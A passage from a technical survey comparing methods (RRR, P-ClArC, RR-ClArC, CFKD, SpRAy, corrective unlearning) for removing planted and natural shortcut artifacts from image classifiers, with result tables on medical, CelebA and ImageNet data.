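| RR-ClArC | 78.8% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 57.0% | 68.5% | 62.6% |

RR-ClArC recovered 96% of the accuracy lost to the brightness artifact without reducing clean accuracy. P-ClArC did practically as well with no training of its own. The test set has only about 1,260 X-rays, too few for a difference of 0.3 points to be meaningful. The best method recovered only 54% of the accuracy lost to the hidden-message artifact.

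The next table gives the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered on the other two networks. A negative number means the method lowered the poisoned accuracy further.

| Network and artifact | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 6% | 85% | 39% | 97% |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | 17% | 12% | 33% | 58% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 45% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
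| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 16% | −27% | 29% | 77% |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 27% | −156% | 46% | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 29% | 7% | 81% | 85% |

RR-ClArC had the highest poisoned accuracy in all nine combinations of network and artifact, tying with P-ClArC on the VGG-16 with timestamps. Its average recovery was about 76%, compared with 53% for A-ClArC and 20% for RRR. P-ClArC averaged 21%, but it worked very well on some networks and ruined others. RR-ClArC's clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average and by 5.5 points in the worst case, the EfficientNet-B0 with hidden messages.

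As Dreyer and colleagues raised λ, the strength of the penalty in RR-ClArC, accuracy on poisoned data improved up to a point and then fell. They expect strong penalties to do harm when the CAV is slightly inaccurate or when the network represents the artifact and valid features in overlapping directions.

They also tested the methods on a natural shortcut, shirt collars in photographs of celebrities. Collars often appear on dark-haired men in suits, so the networks had learned to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair. The poisoned test set consisted of real photographs with collars. RRR came much closer to RR-ClArC here than on the planted timestamps, even though it used automatically generated masks. RRR raised the VGG-16's accuracy on these photographs from 82.8% to 91.2%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 92.6%. For the ResNet-18, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 74.7%, and RR-ClArC raised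 it to 75.3%.

### Why RRR failed on brightness

RRR left the VGG-16's results unchanged at 78.8% on clean X-rays and 49.8% on poisoned ones. The λ that worked best on the validation data was only 0.05 for this network, a thousandth of the value for hidden messages, so the penalty barely affected training. Stronger penalties evidently didn't help.

With a mask over the whole X-ray, the penalty also applies to the bones, and the formula below suggests that it penalises use of the bones even more than use of the brightness. Suppose an artifact changes each of N pixels by δ, and the network's output has the same gradient g with respect to each of them. The output then changes by roughly R = Ngδ. The penalty is Ng², which equals R²/(Nδ²).

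For the same effect on the output, the penalty therefore shrinks as the artifact spreads over more pixels. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels in total. If the network infers age from a growth plate that covers 500 pixels, and the change per pixel is the same, it incurs a penalty about a hundred times as large as if it got an equally strong signal from overall brightness. Raising λ would suppress the network's use of the growth plate long before its use of brightness.

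The same calculation may explain why RRR recovered 19% of the VGG-16's lost accuracy on hidden messages but none on brightness, even though the mask covers the whole image in both cases. A message changes a pixel by at most 7 out of 255, while brightening raises a black pixel by 77. To respond as strongly to the message, the network needs gradients about eleven times as large, which makes the penalty more than a hundred times as large.

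RR-ClArC avoids this problem because brightening an X-ray moves the activations in a fairly consistent direction, which the correlation-based CAV matches closely. The penalty discourages sensitivity to changes in that one direction, and the network can still use the bones. Four fifths of the X-rays in the poisoned age group had normal brightness, so the network had already learned to recognise the group without the added brightness.

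RRR had exact masks for the timestamps, so training could reduce the network's sensitivity to the text without changing its sensitivity to the fish. The VGG-16's poisoned accuracy rose from 43.5% to 49.6%, recovering only 24% of the lost accuracy, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR is effective only for localized artifacts, but their results support this more clearly for brightness than for hidden messages. On the EfficientNet-B0, RRR recovered 29% of the lost accuracy with timestamps and 27% with hidden messages. The difference was large only on the ResNet-18, where RRR recovered 45% with timestamps and 17% with hidden messages.

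### How much the estimated direction matters

The ClArC methods can only be as good as their CAV. In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, the artifact raises the first neuron by 1, but a classifier-based CAV points along (1, −1). If the network's output is the sum of the two neurons, its gradient is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the CAV. The RR-ClArC penalty is therefore zero, even though inserting the artifact still raises the output by 1. P-ClArC also fails, because projecting out (1, −1) changes the artifact's effect from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which still raises the output by 1.

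If the CAV is at an angle θ to the true direction, a gradient that makes the penalty zero can still have a component along the true direction of up to sin θ times the gradient's length. This limit is 80% of the length at an alignment of 60%, and 44% at an alignment of 90%. A small penalty is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked, even when the alignment is good by the usual standards.

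Pahde and colleagues prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that classifiers tend to choose a tilted direction. In their model, the artifact moves the activations by (1, 0), random noise has variance σ² in every direction, and additional noise lies along (sin τ, cos τ). A classifier that uses the direction (1, w) always sees the two groups 1 apart on average, whatever w is, so it can improve the separation only by reducing the noise. The variance of the noise is

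σ²(1 + w²) + (sin τ + w cos τ)²,

which is smallest when

w = −(sin τ cos τ) / (σ² + cos² τ).

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this gives w ≈ −0.83, which is 40 degrees away from the artifact's direction. The correlation-based CAV does not tilt this way, because noise unrelated to the artifact label averages out.

The scale of the activations can also turn a classifier away from the true direction. If one neuron's activations become ten times as large, so does the artifact's effect on it, but a logistic regression without regularisation needs only a tenth of the weight on that neuron. Rescaling the activations before fitting the classifier reduces the error. In Pahde and colleagues' measurements, however, the correlation-based CAVs still aligned better under every rescaling they tried.

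They then ran RR-ClArC with different CAVs on networks trained with timestamps on 1% of melanoma images or with brightened X-rays. The table compares CAVs from a support vector machine (SVM) with correlation-based ones, which they call pattern-CAVs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then poisoned accuracy.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, SVM | RR-ClArC, correlation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
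| VGG-16, timestamp | 82% / 28% | 81% / 36% | 80% / 69% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 84% / 54% | 82% / 59% | 76% / 73% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 78% / 50% | 69% / 70% | 78% / 75% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 76% / 48% | 74% / 73% | 75% / 67% |

On the VGG-16 with timestamps, changing only the type of CAV used in RR-ClArC raised accuracy on poisoned data by 33 points. Testing the method with an SVM alone would have suggested that it barely works.

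The correction was less clearly successful on the ResNet-18 with timestamps. The correlation-based CAV raised poisoned accuracy to 73%, compared with 59% for the SVM, but clean accuracy dropped from 84% to 76%. If timestamps appear on a share p of images in use, whatever the class, the uncorrected network's accuracy is (84 − 30p)% and the corrected network's is (76 − 3p)%, so the correction improves overall accuracy only if p is above about 30%. A hospital might still prefer the corrected network at a lower share, because the uncorrected network's mistakes are concentrated in one diagnosis.

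On brightness, the SVM lowered the VGG-16's clean accuracy by nine points, presumably because the penalty suppressed sensitivity to something the network needed, while the correlation-based CAV did not lower it. The ResNet-18 is an exception, with the SVM ahead by six points on poisoned images. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact's direction in that network. On the EfficientNet-B0, the correlation-based CAV reached 61% accuracy on poisoned images for both artifacts, while the SVM reached 54% for timestamps and 50% for brightness.

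In the ablation in *From Hope to Safety*, correlation-based CAVs also gave the highest poisoned accuracy on all three planted artifacts when used with RR-ClArC on a VGG-16. The layer matters too, and nobody has a reliable rule for choosing it in advance. In *Navigating Neural Space*, correlation-based CAVs did consistently better than classifier-based CAVs in the VGG-16's later layers.

The choice of CAV made much less difference for natural band-aids on skin images. Pasting band-aids into the test images lowered the VGG-16's accuracy from 83% to 75%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 78% with an SVM-based CAV and 79% with a correlation-based one. No CAV improved accuracy on the ResNet-18, and the correlation-based CAV lowered it from 82% to 79% on the EfficientNet-B0. These networks relied little on band-aids, so there was little to correct. The researchers had to cut out the band-aids with estimated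 masks, which makes the measurements less precise than with a planted artifact.

### Medical images, transformers and ECGs

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues extended these tests to more kinds of data and to a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT divides an image into patches and relates all of them to one another, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them in stages. The researchers added a black circle to 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp to 10% of endoscopy images showing disease, and extra brightness to 10% of chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart.

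The table gives the poisoned accuracy after each correction. RRR used exact masks, and the researchers did not run it on brightness.

| Network and artifact | Uncorrected, clean | Uncorrected, poisoned | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, circle | 85% | 25% | 73% | 64% | 58% |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 97% | 67% | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 83% | 53% | – | 82% | 78% |
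| ResNet-50, circle | 87% | 28% | 51% | 76% | 59% |
| ResNet-50, timestamp | 97% | 62% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 81% | 44% | – | 79% | 76% |
| ViT, circle | 81% | 27% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
| ViT, timestamp | 93% | 42% | 54% | 42% | 43% |
| ViT, brightness | 80% | 25% | – | 31% | 32% |

Clean accuracy stayed within four points of the uncorrected network for RRR and within three for RR-ClArC, while P-ClArC lost far more in some cases.

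In these results, the better penalty depends on the network, so a test on a single architecture could have favoured either method. On the VGG-16, RRR beat RR-ClArC by nine points on the circle and by one on the timestamp. On the ResNet-50, with the same images and artifacts, RR-ClArC was ahead by 25 points on the circle and 14 on the timestamp. These differences weaken the impression from *From Hope to Safety* that RR-ClArC is the better penalty throughout.

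P-ClArC was never the best method on the convolutional networks. Pahde and colleagues attribute its weak result on the VGG-16 with the circle to the lack of training. Projecting out the artifact removes the network's usual way of recognising melanomas, and without training the network cannot learn another.

Someone correcting a natural shortcut wouldn't have exact masks for RRR, so the researchers also made masks automatically. They computed a heatmap of the pixels that push an image's activations along the CAV, then used either the heatmap itself or a black-and-white version made by standard thresholding as the mask. On the VGG-16, the black-and-white masks did almost as well as the exact ones, with 73% on the circle and 95% on the timestamp. On the ResNet-50, they reached 43% and 76%, compared with 51% and 82% for exact masks. Planted tests with exact masks can therefore overstate what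 RRR would achieve in practice, though not on every network. All these datasets also have thousands of images, many more than in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison.

The ECG test used a one-dimensional convolutional network and added the static noise to half of the recordings from patients with left ventricular hypertrophy. Accuracy barely reflected the artifact, at 96% on clean recordings and 94% on poisoned ones before any correction, because the network distinguishes 23 conditions and the artifact mainly affects one. The false positive rate for hypertrophy showed the effect much more clearly, rising from 0% to 43% with the noise. RRR, with a mask over the affected second, lowered this rate only to 32%, while RR-ClArC lowered it to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%.

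In the ECG experiment, the internal measures sometimes worsened when the model's results improved. With RRR, the false positive rate fell, but the share of relevance on the affected second rose from 48% to 57%. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC were the two methods that worked, yet both moved the TCAV score slightly further from its neutral value of 0.5, increasing the distance from 0.06 to 0.09 and 0.10 respectively.

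The mismatch is more serious in the vision transformer. RR-ClArC reduced the model's measured sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00 for all three artifacts, from 1.47 for the circle, 0.45 for the timestamp and 0.38 for brightness. Yet accuracy on poisoned data rose by only four points for the circle and six for brightness, and did not rise for the timestamp. A stronger penalty is unlikely to have helped, because the sensitivity it penalises was already zero. The λ chosen on the validation data was only 10 or 50, compared with a billion or more for the VGG-16 and the ResNet-50.

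This is probably because the CAV represented only part of the artifact's effect. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers fitted the transformer's CAVs at its last layer. If they also corrected it there, only the final classification step could change, and that step is close to linear. A sensitivity of zero would then mean that moving any distance along the CAV barely changes the prediction, and that the artifact reaches the output through other directions. An SVM's CAV at that layer could identify the brightened X-rays perfectly, but a network can hold the same information in many directions, and one of them is enough to detect it. RRR penalises sensitivity at the pixels, before the artifact's signal spreads into these directions, which may be why it raised the transformer's accuracy on the circle from 27% to 59%.

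## Testing methods when examples and artifact labels are scarce

The tests in the previous section used thousands of images and mostly gave the correction methods exact artifact labels or masks. A hospital that wants to correct a model may have about a thousand images and no labels for the artifact. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on datasets of roughly that size. They then retested the four methods that need artifact labels, using labels they inferred from the model's heatmaps.

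### Five small datasets

In the simplest dataset, Squares, each image shows a small red square at a random position on a plain background. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the artifact is the brightness of the background. CelebA Smiling contains photographs of celebrities' faces with a watermark in the corner, whose opacity correlates with smiling. In CelebA Blond, hair colour correlates with gender, and in Camelyon17, tumours correlate with the colour cast of one hospital's tissue images. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has a natural shortcut, which is size. Its microscope images show ovarian follicles at two stages of growth that differ in their layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage also tend to be larger.

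There are nine settings: Follicles, which has 1,507 images, and the symmetric and asymmetric 98-to-2 versions, described earlier, of the other four datasets, which have 1,000 images each. In these versions, each rare group has only eight training and two validation images.

For each setting, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and kept the checkpoint with the best ordinary validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, that checkpoint scored 97.5% on the validation set but 51.1% on a test set with four equal groups. It classified every training image correctly, including the 16 that contradict the shortcut, but got only 1.8% right in the worst test group, so it had memorised the counterexamples without learning anything general from them.

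### Two methods that rebalance the groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a group of eight images out of 800 counts for 1%. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses and also adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a setting. This addition is seven times as large for a group of eight as for a group of 392, because √(392/8) = 7. A large network can still get a low loss on the eight images by memorising them, so Group DRO also needs a strong penalty on large network weights.

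Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch. Delzer and Bender applied it to the already trained networks so that every method would start from the same point. Most of these networks had already memorised the rare images, so their losses were close to zero and provided little training signal. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, and sometimes more than a thousand.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer, on the assumption that the network has already learned the valid features but that this layer gives them too little weight. The method's developers recommend refitting on images held out from the original training, and in their experiment the balanced set was a quarter the size of the training set. Here the 32 images all came from the training set, and in most settings the network already classified all of them correctly.

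DFR did much better on Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially got 81.6% of them right. It raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, the second-best result on that dataset. Its poor results elsewhere therefore probably have more to do with the 32 images than with the method.

### Adding altered examples that a teacher relabels

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) supplies the missing counterexamples by editing images and having a teacher label them with their true class. For example, if an image shows a serious face with a faint watermark, a model that relies on the watermark will predict "smiling" once CFKD's generator makes the watermark more opaque. The teacher labels the edited image "serious", and it is added to the training set as a counterexample.

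The original version of the method, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also kept edits that changed the true class and gave them the new label. Delzer and Bender discarded these edits because such images tend to fall into groups that are already large. They made four edits of each training and validation image, about 4,000 per dataset, then retrained only the last layer.

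### Results with true artifact labels

The other two methods were P-ClArC, with some fine-tuning added, and RR-ClArC. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Squares, asymmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% / 1.8% | 68.1% / 12.0% | 51.3% / 7.3% | 59.4% / 1.0% |
| DFR | 52.1% / 4.8% | 73.9% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 34.1% | 58.2% / 1.5% |
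| Group DRO | 61.3% / 50.3% | 77.1% / 58.8% | 56.3% / 4.8% | 64.0% / 42.7% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% / 37.3% | 85.2% / 63.0% | 65.9% / 27.6% | 65.6% / 14.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% / 53.6% | 92.4% / 81.0% | 68.7% / 32.6% | 80.5% / 65.4% |
| CFKD | 94.5% / 88.3% | 91.5% / 78.0% | 79.6% / 51.2% | 86.6% / 84.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second-highest in two. Its mean across all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% without correction.

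CFKD's lead was smaller on worst group accuracy. It came first in four settings and averaged 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD and RR-ClArC had similar average accuracy (78.7% and 81.3%), but CFKD's worst group accuracy was only 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging the edited tissue images requires a pathologist's knowledge.

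### How far to trust the ranking

CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on unpoisoned data with equal groups. Anyone who had such a model could use it instead of the corrected one. There is some evidence that a person can do the teacher's job. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared several teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation. A person, a model trained on unpoisoned data and a program with masks of the valid feature all improved the network, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing. However, anyone can see whether a square is bright, whereas checking thousands of edited tissue images for tumours would be slow and expensive.

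The other four methods also had help, since they received perfect artifact labels, which CFKD does not use. Which kind of help takes less work to provide depends on the task. Labelling a watermark is probably easier than judging thousands of edited faces, but if nobody has identified the artifact, only the teacher's kind of help is available.

Bender and colleagues found that CFKD also improved networks trained on data with no planted correlation. They attribute this to the teacher passing on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts, though extra training images with reliable labels might help even without such shortcuts. The score after correction therefore reflects both the removal of the planted shortcut and a general improvement in the classifier.

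The small validation sets also favoured CFKD. For the other methods, Delzer and Bender chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation set. A network that classifies half of a rare group correctly will get both of that group's validation images right a quarter of the time. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to search, so the search is likely to select settings that scored well by luck. Delzer and Bender mostly ran CFKD with default settings and decided when to stop it using the share of edited validation images whose true class had changed, according to the teacher. This measure uses many more images, but it also relies on the teacher trained on unpoisoned data.

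The second round of tests gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. On Squares, RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version and P-ClArC fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one, even though the recovered artifact labels were almost identical to the true ones. CFKD's lead over the next-best method is larger than that nine-point drop in only two of its six wins, on symmetric Squares and symmetric Smiling. On Follicles, it led DFR by 1.2 points on a test set of about 150 images, a difference that one or two images could produce.

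The study is also not independent of CFKD. Sidney Bender was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced it, and he and Delzer were both authors of the 2025 paper. The two later papers report identical averages for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the four symmetric datasets and Follicles, so these figures probably come from the same runs. The 2026 study adds the asymmetric versions, the worst group accuracies and the tests with recovered labels. DFR's results changed between the papers, from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles, so its ranking evidently depends a lot on how it is run.

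CFKD's advantage may also be smaller for pretrained networks. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images. CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points on the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points on UNI. CFKD also depends on the generator. When they replaced their own generator with each of three older ones, CFKD did not improve the Camelyon17 network, and only one of the three helped on Squares.

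CFKD looks like a good choice when data are scarce and someone can reliably judge the edited images. The evidence that it generally beats RR-ClArC is weaker than its six wins out of nine suggest.

### Recovering the artifact labels from heatmaps

To recover the artifact labels, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which assumes that images the model classifies for the same reason have similar heatmaps. It works as follows:

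1. Compute a heatmap hᵢ for every image, either at the pixels or at a later layer.
2. Give each pair of neighbouring heatmaps a similarity, such as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and set the similarity of all other pairs to zero.
3. Collect the similarities in a matrix S and compute L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each image's total similarity to the others.
4. Use the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the images, and look for clusters.

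If the heatmaps form two groups with no similarity between them, L has two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and all images in a group get the same coordinates. Real groups overlap somewhat, so images in the same group end up close together instead of at a single point. A person then has to decide what each cluster means.

The next table gives the accuracy of the resulting labels, which is the share of images in each SpRAy group that belong there.

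| Dataset | Large groups | Small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100%, 99.8% | 100%, 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1%, 99.4% | 20.0%, 58.3% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric (tumour images only) | 99.6% | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 87.3%, 96.5% | 76.1%, 63.4% |

SpRAy gave no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling, for either version of Blond, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17.

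The 20% is for serious faces with an opaque watermark. Of the 30 images SpRAy put in this group, six were correct. The training and validation images contained ten such faces, so SpRAy found more than half of them. The poor result surprised Delzer and Bender because SpRAy is known for finding a watermark. But in their data only the watermark's opacity varies, which is harder to see in a heatmap than whether a watermark is present.

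Even the good results depended on knowing what to look for, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the artifact could have got the same labels. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, and the best layer for the heatmaps differed between datasets.

Bad labels hurt some methods more than others. On symmetric Smiling, P-ClArC's average fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%. This is plausible for a correlation-based CAV, because mislabelled images that are otherwise typical of their class shorten the difference between the two group averages without changing its direction, and P-ClArC uses only the direction. RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, probably because the mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice of configuration, not because the CAV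 was noisy. Another of its 20 best-scoring configurations would have done about as well as RR-ClArC did with true labels.

RR-ClArC with recovered labels scored 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. A method with few settings may be safer if the labels are doubtful.

### Artifacts that nobody meant to plant

In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped the healthy tissue by a black bar that covers part of a few images from one hospital. Delzer and Bender had not planted the bar, but in their sample it appeared only in images of healthy tissue. The way they planted the colour cast made this likely, because that hospital supplied 490 of the healthy images and only ten of the tumour images. If five of its images have a bar, the chance that all five show healthy tissue is about 0.98⁵, or 90%. As with the water jets, selecting images for one feature also selects for other features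 that occur with it.

In Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender, which suggests that the background had also become correlated with hair colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds, so they could not measure how much the networks relied on them.

These extra shortcuts weaken the main advantage of a planted test, which is that the evaluator knows what the model might be using. A method could remove all reliance on the colour cast and still look poor because the network also uses the bar. Pasting a watermark onto randomly chosen images of a class avoids the inherited correlations, but with eight images in a group, other correlations can easily arise by chance. It would be sensible to run SpRAy on the uncorrected model before testing any correction, and to redraw the sample if an unplanned artifact turns up.

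### Finding more examples from a few known ones

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues instead start with a few images known to carry the artifact. These can come from an outlier search like SpRAy or from a search for unusual concepts inside the network. The researchers compute a CAV h from these images and score every other image by h · a(x), where a(x) is the image's activations at the chosen layer. A person then inspects the highest-scoring images and corrects their artifact labels, which gives a better CAV for the next round.

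This saves work because the person checks a ranked list instead of the whole dataset. If ten images in 500 carry a watermark and all ten rank in the top 50, the other 450 need no inspection. Pahde and colleagues prefer a CAV to a single neuron because several neurons may respond to the same artifact, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They also describe a version that ranks images by relevance to a particular class, for features that are valid for one class and misleading for another.

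They report finding both planted and natural artifacts in all four of their medical datasets, using convolutional networks and a vision transformer. However, the ranking can only find images that the network represents similarly to the starting ones. If all the known timestamps are white, black ones might rank low. A test with planted artifacts can check for this because the evaluator knows how many there are.

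### Correcting a model when only some altered examples are known

A search usually finds only some of the altered examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate problem, in which a developer has identified a share α of the manipulated training examples and wants to undo the effect of all of them on a trained model.

Deleting the known examples and retraining may not help unless most of the affected examples have been found. In one test, Goel and colleagues turned a few pixels white in 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Retraining brought no improvement until they had identified at least 80% of the 500, which left at most 100 altered images, or about 0.2% of the data. The network could still learn the trigger from only slightly more than 100 images. The 36 or so timestamps that misled the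 melanoma classifiers present the same problem, since deleting 30 of them would leave six to learn from.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, worked with only 50 of the 500 images. It compares how much each weight matters for the known altered images and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the altered ones. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 points, from 90.5% to about 82%. It failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because the response to a trigger depends on a few weights, whereas confusion between two classes is spread over many.

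They also found that the Scrub method did much better on a medical dataset with two classes. Scrub pushes the model away from the wrong label, and with two classes that leaves only the right one. Results on two-class data, which includes all of Delzer and Bender's datasets, may therefore not carry over to problems with more classes.

Later work has relaxed the requirements further. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poisoned training images from as little as one test image that they cause the model to misclassify. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tasks by the share of altered examples found and by how much those examples resemble one another. This regularity is lowest for random label errors and highest for a fixed trigger. Regular corruption is the hardest for retraining, because the model learns the whole pattern from a few leftover examples.

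Their method, REM, adds spare neurons to the network, unlearns the known altered images in the original part, and then trains on all the data again. During this training, the known altered images all pass through the same spare neurons, which are meant to absorb the pattern from the undiscovered altered images too. REM then deletes the spare neurons. Schoepf and colleagues score a method by multiplying its accuracy on clean test images by its accuracy on altered ones, judged by their correct labels. They averaged scores over three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100% of the altered images. On CIFAR-10, REM scored 73%, compared with 49% for retraining and 32% for the uncorrected network.

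*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUTS, a method that doesn't use the training data. It requires only a small set of other images, to which the developer adds the suspected trigger and the wrong label. Fine-tuning on this set strengthens the model's response to the trigger and moves its weights from θ to θ′. CUTS then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, to θ − β(θ′ − θ), using the smallest β for which the trigger works on at most 1% of the set.

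In tests on a large pretrained network, CUTS scored 90.3% on a measure that combines accuracy with resistance to the trigger, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean images scored zero, because images without the trigger provide no training signal to change the network's response to it. Similarly, Palepu and Beam's ordinary X-ray network kept its shortcut after further training on unmarked images.

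In the experiments with REM and CUTS, as in those of Goel and colleagues, the altered images had wrong labels, whereas planted shortcuts usually leave the labels correct. A melanoma image with a timestamp is still a good example of a melanoma, so unlearning it could also weaken the model's ability to recognise the disease. With CUTS, a developer could probably avoid this by adding timestamps to images of benign moles and labelling them as melanomas, so that only the timestamp supports the label.

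## Checking whether a correction harms valid features or shifts reliance to another shortcut

Removing a shortcut can also remove valid evidence, or leave the model vulnerable to a second shortcut whose effect the first had been offsetting. Accuracy on the poisoned test set can rise in both cases, so an evaluator has to check for these problems separately.

### When the artifact shares a direction with valid features

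P-ClArC is harmless only if clean images barely differ along the artifact's CAV. Bareeva and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 trained on *FunnyBirds* images with green boxes and flipped labels. Clean birds varied considerably along the box's CAV, and class 1 birds scored high on it. The box and the features of class 1 predicted the same label during training, which may be why the network represents them similarly. In ISIC 2019, pale skin and white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis, scored high on the CAV for light reflections.

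Some of the ten background objects planted in class 0 of the ten-class bird dataset overlapped even more with valid features. In an EfficientNet-B0, Bareeva and colleagues found that one object's CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of class 2 and −0.80 with that of class 4. Projecting out this CAV removes much of what distinguishes the two classes. They computed the CAVs from sets of birds generated with and without each object, so the overlap probably isn't mainly due to poor CAV estimation.

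*From Hope to Safety* reports the most extreme damage, on an EfficientNet-B0 trained on melanoma images with hidden messages. P-ClArC cut its clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%, and cut accuracy on the poisoned images, which it was meant to improve, from 62.9% to 29.6%. This may be because the researchers computed the CAV from melanomas alone. If the clean reference level also came from melanomas, P-ClArC moved every other lesion to the melanoma level along a direction that the network partly uses for the diagnosis. The 19.7% clean accuracy is close to the 18% that a network would get by calling every lesion a melanoma.

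This result could not have been predicted from the network or the artifact alone. The same architecture lost no clean accuracy when P-ClArC removed timestamps from ImageNet pictures. A VGG-16 lost only about one point on the hidden messages, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 56.6% when P-ClArC removed the natural collar shortcut from celebrity photographs.

A better direction can reduce the damage. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, put a timestamp on 40% of the blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the two artifacts' CAVs would overlap. They then adjusted the CAVs for the timestamp, the box and the dataset's 40 labelled attributes together, adding the penalty

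‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where each row of C is a CAV of length 1 and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between pairs of CAVs, so the penalty is zero when all of them are at right angles.

With the ordinary correlation-based concept activation vector (CAV), P-ClArC improved a VGG-16 slightly on images with timestamps but lowered its clean accuracy considerably. The clean test set contains no boxes, so this loss must come from the CAV's overlap with real facial features. With the adjusted CAV, the network did well on both test sets. However, if the penalty on overlap between CAVs is too strong, the CAVs end up at right angles but no longer match their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues guard against this by monitoring how well each CAV separates images with and without its concept, but *Navigating Neural Space* found that good separation is a poor guide to whether a CAV points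 in the right direction.

### A misleading feature for one class can be evidence for another

Although a timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench, printed digits are good evidence for a digital clock. To find the ImageNet classes at risk from a correction, Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to images of all classes and recorded which outputs of pretrained networks rose the most. For VGG-16, the top 20 included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". They also included "bathing cap" and "nematode", which have no obvious connection to timestamps.

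A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly lowered the VGG-16's accuracy on clean images of these classes. RRR and RR-ClArC, which penalise gradients, did not, because Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalties only to the output for "tench". When they applied RR-ClArC to all classes, it did about as much harm as A-ClArC and P-ClArC, so penalising gradients does not by itself prevent the harm.

This kind of damage barely changes average accuracy. P-ClArC lowered the VGG-16's clean accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 68.7% to 68.3%. Twenty classes are 2% of ImageNet's total, so a 20-point drop on each would lower the average by only 0.4 points.

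The ResNet-18 is an exception because P-ClArC raised its accuracy on the related classes. P-ClArC moves images to the average clean level of the timestamp's direction, so it adds some of that direction to images that have less than average. This can help a network recognise scoreboards, but the benefit is accidental and isn't a reason to prefer the method.

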